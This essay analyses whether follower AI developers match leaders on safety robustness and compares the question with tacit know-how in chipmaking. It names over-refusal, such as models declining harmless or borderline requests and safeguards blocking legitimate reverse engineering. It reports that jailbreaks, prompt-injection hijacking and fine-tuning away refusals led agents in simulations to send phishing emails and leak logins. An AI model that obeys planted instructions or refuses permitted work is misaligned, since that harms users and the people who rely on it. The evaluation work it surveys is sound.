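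Capability benchmarks don't measure resistance to jailbreaks or hijacking, because nobody in them is trying to make the model misbehave. Evaluators may also switch off some safeguards first, as CAISI did for the US models. Benchmark scores average over many problems, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt at an attack has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the model resists 99.5% of attempts, which would be an excellent benchmark score. Yet an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

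Developers can train a model to resist published attacks, so a fixed set of old attacks can become less informative over time, much like a public benchmark. Adaptive testing, in which the evaluator develops new attacks against the particular model, is closer to a held-out test. In CAISI's tests, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version, but the attack success rate rose sharply when CAISI designed new attacks for it.

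### DeepSeek in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives these rates as 95 to 100% and 5 to 12%, which presumably come from a different part of the same tests.

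Some other developers also had weak defences. In an early 2025 Cisco test reported by SecurityWeek, an automated attack worked on all 50 harmful requests put to DeepSeek's original R1 and on 26% of those put to OpenAI's o1. Its success rate against the other models tested was between 36% and 96%.

A little over nine months after its DeepSeek report, CAISI published much better results for GLM-5.2. CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and gave the attacker four goals. For each model and each combination of hiding place and goal, it used a practice set to choose the best of 31 public attacks, then ran that attack on fresh scenarios. None of the chosen attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

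CAISI then had an automated system develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. This part of the test covered only one attacker goal and one place to plant the attack, with five runs, so it gives a rough ranking but little information about the size of the gap.

The results on misuse were more mixed. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public ones. It refused most of them both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models but more often, and in more detail, than the US ones. (CAISI graded these answers for compliance and detail, not for accuracy.)

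GLM-5.2 also never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working software attack. These tasks weren't framed as openly malicious, and defenders do similar work, so a refusal wouldn't always be right. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't prevent such work either.

### Later tests of followers

A model that refuses direct harmful requests can still be easy to jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported that DeepSeek's larger V4 model, V4 Pro, refused every direct harmful request they sent it, but that jailbreaks worked 98 to 100% of the time in every subject they tested.

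Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had a similar weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic found the model, as released, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but two simple ways around its refusals worked 64% and 92% of the time. Anthropic is a competitor that had been calling for AI regulation, so it had reasons to publicise the weakness. Irregular, the security company that caught GLM-5.3 using memorised code, asked it to carry out 13 simulated attacks on computer systems, and it refused none of them, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

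Reflection's November tests are the broadest comparison of open-weight models. The first column below shows how often each model refused harmful biology requests or steered the user towards something safe. About half of the conversations in Reflection's wider set tried to get around a model's limits. For the second column, another AI model played a malicious user who pressed an agent to do harm for up to 15 turns, adapting to its replies. These scenarios did not include weapons of mass destruction or hacking. The last two columns show how often one fixed attack hijacked each model in 949 attempts, first without and then with a short warning in the agent's instructions.

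| Model | Declined harmful biology requests | Did harm for a persistent user | Hijacked | Hijacked, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (Reflection) | 83% | 14.5% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 87% | 18.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 78% | 47.0% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 63% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57% | 21.0% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 66% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
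| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% | 13.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 52.7% | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Chinese models still decline fewer harmful biology requests than the three US models, but the newest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did better than all three in the other tests. Reflection had little reason to favor them, since they beat its own model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did far better than V4 Flash, although it is also nearly twice the size.

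The table includes no closed models, so it can't show whether followers have caught up with the leaders. Its zeros also apply only to one old, published attack. Reflection hired the security company Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could find a way to hijack Beam in most scenarios. Kimi K3 might resist that kind of search better than Beam, but a score of zero against a fixed attack doesn't show that it would.

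### Skill or effort

There is only weak evidence that robustness comes automatically with general ability, so followers may not acquire it as they catch up on other capabilities. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Every model was hijacked at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed US model that did worse than models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

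Models with higher scores on GPQA, a set of science questions, were slightly harder to hijack, with a correlation of −0.31 between score and attack success. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship or with none. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similarly weak link in its Agent Security Challenge, where capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

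The link between capability and resistance looks stronger among models from the same company. In the competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Opus, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku, the smallest. DeepSeek V4 Pro likewise did better than V4 Flash in every column of Reflection's table. A more capable model may benefit more from the same safety training, but differences in training between companies seem to matter more.

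UK AISI thinks that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into building, testing and deploying them. In one comparison, its experts needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biology requests on one leading system, but more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later. This comparison measures the attackers' effort, so it doesn't show what the developer spent on the defences. The testers jailbroke both systems, as they have every system they have tested.

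Adversarial testing doesn't have to be very expensive. The hijacking competition offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 in prizes per attack. Staff and computing would cost extra, but most followers could presumably afford a similar competition.

Followers might have more trouble getting the attacks that others have already found. Dziemian and colleagues shared attack data with partner developers and with the UK and US governments, but none of the partners they name is a Chinese company. They published only 95 of the attacks, all of which worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but not on any of the closed models. The unpublished attacks are probably more useful for training. Those that beat Opus 4.5 also worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks developed against Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. Like private training environments,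 a collection of strong attacks gives leaders an advantage, but a follower can build its own.

### Priorities and hosted classifiers

Some of the gap seems to reflect priorities. One of the jailbreaks that worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro had been public since the previous model and still worked unchanged. Blocking an attack that is already on social media shouldn't require rare skill, although blocking every variation on it is much harder. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results of its own on agent security or safeguards for GLM-5.2, which may be another sign that these were low priorities.

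Those priorities may now be changing. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive hacking ability of their latest models. China's commerce ministry had proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Reducing a dangerous ability is different from training a model to refuse, because a jailbreak can't bring out a skill the model lacks. These reductions also make followers' lag harder to measure, since a low score on hacking tests may now be partly deliberate.

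Another part of the gap comes from how companies offer their models. A company that hosts a model can add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. UK AISI credits recent progress on biology partly to such monitoring, along with better safety training and faster fixes for known weaknesses.

CAISI's July comparison includes this advantage, because CAISI tested the US models with their hosted safeguards on and ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with nothing added. The results fairly reflect what a customer gets in each case, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves. With good classifiers, GLM-5.2 might have refused as many biology questions as the US models did.

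However, hosting a model doesn't guarantee that it's protected. Struppek and colleagues attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own paid service, where the company could have screened every request, and the attacks still nearly always succeeded. A developer that can make one model robust also doesn't necessarily make all its models equally robust. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 models were among the hardest to hijack in the competition, but its open-weight gpt-oss-120b was among the easiest in Reflection's tests. This isn't a clean comparison, because the tests differ and gpt-oss-120b is probably a much smaller model.

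### What the defences cost users

The warning in Reflection's table is a few lines telling the agent to treat what it reads as data and to take instructions only from its user. It cut the hijacking rate of gpt-oss-120b from 32.5% to 5.2%. Across the eleven models tested, the share of ordinary tasks completed in the same set-up changed by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Any follower could copy this defence in an afternoon. Reflection didn't test whether an attacker who knew about the warning could write an attack that gets around it.

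Models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. Beam refused or redirected 89% of harmful requests, the highest rate of any model in Reflection's comparison, but it complied with only 82% of harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects and 71% of borderline requests that were still acceptable. The effect was small in everyday use, with Beam refusing or redirecting 3.4% of 100,000 ordinary prompts, compared with 2.8% for GLM-5.2.

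Among legitimate users, safeguards mainly hinder those whose work looks dangerous. When Hugging Face was investigating the attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on Claude models blocked its reverse engineering because they misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Because some customers prefer weaker safeguards, a follower may choose them.

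### Why open weights limit the comparison

Anyone who downloads a model can train its refusals away. When Anthropic did this, the refusal rate fell to 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Whoever runs the model can also leave out any classifiers, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Results like CAISI's for GLM-5.2 therefore show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts, while a determined attacker can also retrain it.

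This applies to every open-weight model. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, people could remove its refusals too. A follower that releases its weights can't match a closed model's protection against misuse just by copying its safety training. It could keep its best model private, as Alibaba did with the full version of its latest flagship, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model it releases. UK AISI describes early evidence that removing certain harmful data before training can work, but says it is unclear how precisely developers can do this.

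Resistance to hijacking differs from resistance to jailbreaks because it protects the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it. A company that uses GLM-5.2 to sort its email benefits just as much when it runs the model on its own servers, and it can add its own warning or filter. Open weights still help attackers, who can download the same model and practise on it without a developer noticing the failed attempts.

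### Whether GLM-5.2 shows that robustness can be copied

GLM-5.2 resisted the published hijacking attacks that CAISI used, less than a year after CAISI found DeepSeek's models far behind. The near-zero results for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Reflection's test suggest that GLM-5.2 is not an exception. Robustness to known attacks now looks cheap to copy.

It is less clear that Z.ai achieved this deliberately. The improvement may be a side effect of training the model to stick to a user's goal over long tasks. Some of it may also have come from Claude. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of collecting millions of Claude's answers, and a model trained on a robust agent's transcripts could learn to ignore planted instructions. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

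GLM-5.2 still trailed on tailored attacks and biology questions, and the case for easy copying is much weaker there. The gap seems to come more from effort and hosted classifiers than from a skill that only leaders have, but no follower has yet shown that it can close the gap with closed models under adaptive testing. The effort also has to continue, because attackers keep looking for new weaknesses. A follower that matches last year's defences may still be easy to attack this year, whereas a mathematics score stays valid once a follower reaches it.

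## Chipmaking know-how as a comparison

A follower with plenty of computing power would still have to learn to use it well. In chipmaking, this kind of learning takes years, even for companies that can buy the best machines. Intel could buy the same equipment as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, but TSMC overtook it in the late 2010s. If training AI models depends on similar know-how, computing power alone won't let followers catch up.

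### Why a good yield is hard to copy

A factory makes many identical chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It deposits a layer of material, prints a pattern on it with light, etches away the parts it doesn't need, and repeats the process for the next layer. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps. The yield is the share of chips that work.

The simplest yield formula assumes that fatal defects land at random. If a chip has an area of A square centimetres and the factory leaves D defects per square centimetre, the chip has A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none is

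yield = e^(−A × D)

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield for a 1 cm² chip | Yield for an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

Nvidia's H100 has an area of about 8 square centimetres, so a defect rate that a maker of small chips could live with would be ruinous for an AI chip. (Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than the formula predicts. Makers can also sell some damaged chips with the faulty parts turned off.)

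The difference between a good factory and a poor one is tiny at any single step. If 500 steps contribute equally, each step adds about one fatal defect per seven wafers in a factory with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and about five in a factory with 0.5. Lowering the defect rate takes a long time. Intel (1998) gives typical yields of 40% in 1975 and 85% in 1997, while chips grew from 30 to 150 square millimetres. By the formula, defects fell from about 3 per square centimetre to 0.11.

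Engineers can't perfect chipmaking steps one at a time, because changing one affects others. By the 1990s, even the air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water could affect the result. A company that buys every machine that a leading factory uses doesn't get any of the factory's settings with them.

### The laser that nobody built from papers

Some of this know-how is tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but cannot fully write down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it in laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, two years after first getting one to work.

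The laser was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Yet Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one.

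Even the inventors didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that everyone thought unimportant. The instructions for the electrodes gave equations for a curved shape and implied that it had to be very exact. One laboratory found the shape impossible to make, but two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly by hand and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought the laboratory that couldn't make the shape could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the others.

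Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted on the web page *Collins*, also reports that nobody succeeded in building a laser with help from a "middle man" who had not built one himself.

Part of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first, and some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Tacit knowledge also did not always cause a long delay. A British and a French laboratory built the more advanced version within six months of the Canadians. But Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge, according to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000).

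### Intel copies its own factories

Intel struggled to copy its own processes, even though it had every document, employee and machine it needed. In the 1980s, its yield fell every time it moved a new technology from development to a production factory, then slowly recovered. Staff called this the "Intel U", after the shape of the yield curve.

Intel's solution was "Copy Exactly!". Engineers at the new factory had to copy everything that might matter, including suppliers, plumbing, the clean room and training methods. They couldn't substitute a better pump or a straighter pipe, even if the pressure stayed the same. In one transfer, a subtle fault appeared in the chips' metal wiring. Because nearly everything else matched, engineers had only two possible causes to check, and within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in the settings.

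Intel says the method eliminated the U. The company found it easier to copy thousands of irrelevant details than to work out which details were relevant. A rival that can't see inside the factory can't copy it this way.

### Liang Mong-song and SMIC's 7-nanometre chips

A rival can hire a chipmaker's former employees, though. Liang Mong-song spent nearly 20 years at TSMC and, according to AppleInsider, was one of the main developers of its FinFET process, which gives transistors a raised fin to control the current better. He left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for promotion, and later became a chief technology officer at Samsung. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court ruled that he had given TSMC's secrets to Samsung. It barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015).

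The leak may have helped Samsung catch up with TSMC and pass it in 14-nanometre chips, according to an EE Times report summarised by MacTech (2015). Business Next credits Liang with doing this almost single-handedly. That seems unlikely, because Samsung was already one of the world's most experienced chipmakers. It is also unclear how much of any benefit came from Liang's skill and how much from secrets that someone could have written down.

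According to Lien and Shen's *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?*, Liang moved in 2017 to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which hoped he would help it start making FinFET chips. He was one of hundreds of chip specialists who went from Taiwan to the mainland (South China Morning Post). In 2023, engineers who took apart a Huawei phone found a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. TSMC had begun mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so SMIC was at most about five years behind. The discovery came six years after Liang joined SMIC, so the work was slow even with the right people.

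SMIC made the chip without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns using light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC instead splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn with an older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machine, as Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* explains. Three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more. Each exposure has to line up with the last, so errors accumulate, and designers may leave extra space to allow for them.

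The yield formula shows how these costs multiply. A wafer with 700 square centimetres of usable area gives about 633 good 1-square-centimetre chips at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. If extra spacing makes each chip 30% larger and extra exposures raise the defect rate to 0.3, the same wafer gives about 365. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company can match a leader's chip and still be unable to make it cheaply.

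Memory chips offer a better test of know-how, because Micron, a US company, developed a competitive generation without EUV. China's CXMT also works without EUV, but Morgan Stanley estimates that it gets about a third as many bits from each wafer as Western competitors do. The bank attributes only around a third of this shortfall to CXMT's older process. The rest must have other causes, presumably including lower yields and less compact designs. Still, Morgan Stanley regards access to lithography as a "hard ceiling" on Chinese memory, and Micron has since adopted EUV.

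### China's attempt to build an EUV machine

Copying the machine is harder still. In early 2025, a team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a secure Shenzhen laboratory, according to a Reuters investigation reported in Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The engineers worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines (Semafor, *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'*, 2025). By October 2026 the prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. Beijing was aiming for 2028, but people familiar with the project thought 2030 more realistic, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*.

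A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, has separately shown an EUV light source that it says produces over 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares it with Western sources from around 2012, which produced about 11 watts. That comparison may overstate the start-up's progress, because Langdao Silex seems to measure the light where it forms, while ASML measures what is left after mirrors have collected it. ASML spent more than 20 years on its light source with two specialist partners. The light source is also only one part of a machine, and getting all the parts to work together reliably is the hardest job.

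Experts doubt China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within the next decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). That could still be compatible with a first chip in 2030, because a machine can make one chip long before it can make millions. Chinese companies are also far behind in producing the older DUV machines. They were aiming for about five a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

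### What the equivalent know-how in AI would be

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists several kinds of AI innovation, including better ways to select data, changes to the training process and methods for spreading a training run over many chips. Some are faster ways to do the same calculation, so a developer can check them without a large training run. Most of the others need experiments, and these are the innovations that most resemble chipmaking.

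A leader learns what to skip from its failed experiments. Suppose there are 20 plausible changes to a training method and only three of them help. Testing each change alone takes 20 experiments, and testing every pair, in case they interact, takes another 190. If each experiment uses 1% as much compute as the final training run, all 210 use more compute than two final runs. A developer that already knows which three changes help needs only six experiments to test them alone and in pairs.

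A follower that learns of those three changes from a published paper gets most of the saving. It won't need the list of failures if it copies the leader's set-up closely. But a follower with different chips or data, or a smaller model, can't be sure the same changes will work, so it has to repeat some of the search.

Data preparation is hard to describe in a paper. Developers filter web pages, remove duplicates and decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. They may discover a bad choice only after weeks of training, much as a chipmaker may not find a fault until it tests the finished wafer.

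A large training run can also become unstable. The model's errors suddenly jump, and the team has to decide whether to go back to a saved copy, skip some data or make smaller adjustments at each step. A team that has seen this before will probably lose less time.

The order of training matters too, because a developer has to judge when a model is ready for harder reinforcement-learning tasks.

### What followers spend on experiments

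If publications and rumours conveyed all of this know-how, followers could skip the experiments and spend most of their research compute on final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used two Chinese followers' stock-market filings and estimates of the compute behind each released model, and found that neither company spent most of its research compute on final runs.

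| Company | Research computing over a year | Share spent on final training runs | Other research computing per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Z.ai split its budget in almost the same way as OpenAI. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, as one would expect of a company that learns from others, but that share falls to about 12% if the final runs exclude its video model. Denain and Wu call the evidence on catching up inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

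The "other" spending includes generating training data, models that were never released and research into the companies' own ideas, so not all of it is rediscovery. The shares also don't show how much absolute spending differed. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research computing other than final runs, roughly 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. OpenAI had stronger models and more products, so the companies aren't directly comparable. But the figures are consistent with followers paying much less than leaders did for the same knowledge, though still paying something.

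### Where the comparison breaks down

These parallels come from separate studies, none of which compares the two industries. Epoch AI discusses how followers reproduce leaders' methods but doesn't mention chipmaking as a precedent, and neither do Denain and Wu. Business Next argues that people matter more than EUV machines, but it makes that claim only about the chip industry.

The most obvious difference is that software can be copied perfectly. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working TEA laser, could not get it to work and gave up. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same model. They don't learn from it how to train the next one, but it gives them a better starting point than any finished chip gives a rival chipmaker. Rivals can also train their own models on its outputs through distillation, whereas taking a chip apart reveals its structure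 but not the settings used to make it.

AI experiments are also faster. A wafer takes months to go through an advanced factory, while a small training experiment can finish overnight. A follower can therefore work through many more failed attempts in AI than in chipmaking over the same period.

People carry know-how in both industries, but AI researchers usually face fewer obstacles when they change employers. A court in Taiwan sentenced a former TSMC engineer to ten years in prison over leaked 2-nanometre secrets, according to Taiwan News. AI researchers' job changes don't always help followers, though. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there (Epoch AI).

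The strongest evidence against the comparison is that followers in AI have mostly trailed by months, while Chinese chipmakers trail by years. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Some of the chipmakers' lag is due to machines they can't buy, though, so the difference in know-how is smaller than the difference in lag.

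New companies have also risen much faster in AI than in chipmaking. TSMC, founded in 1987, took about three decades to overtake Intel. xAI, founded in 2023, took about two years to match OpenAI's o3. Its enormous training run suggests that a developer short of know-how can sometimes pay for more computation instead of waiting, though most followers can't afford to.

### The abilities it fits best

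The comparison is weakest for competition mathematics, short coding problems and other skills that a program can check, because a follower can tell within hours whether its model has improved.

The comparison with chipmaking is more convincing for long autonomous work, because a follower that buys or generates thousands of training tasks still has to discover the loopholes in their graders one by one. Judgement about which research questions to pursue is probably even more tacit, but for now it comes mostly from people rather than models, and a follower can hire those people.

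The closest match to chipmaking know-how is training at a scale, or on hardware, that the follower has never used. When DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, it had changed part of a process that worked, like a chip factory manager who replaces the pumps. Chinese followers that lose access to Nvidia chips will have to switch hardware too, and leaders' papers about training on Nvidia or Google hardware will help them less.
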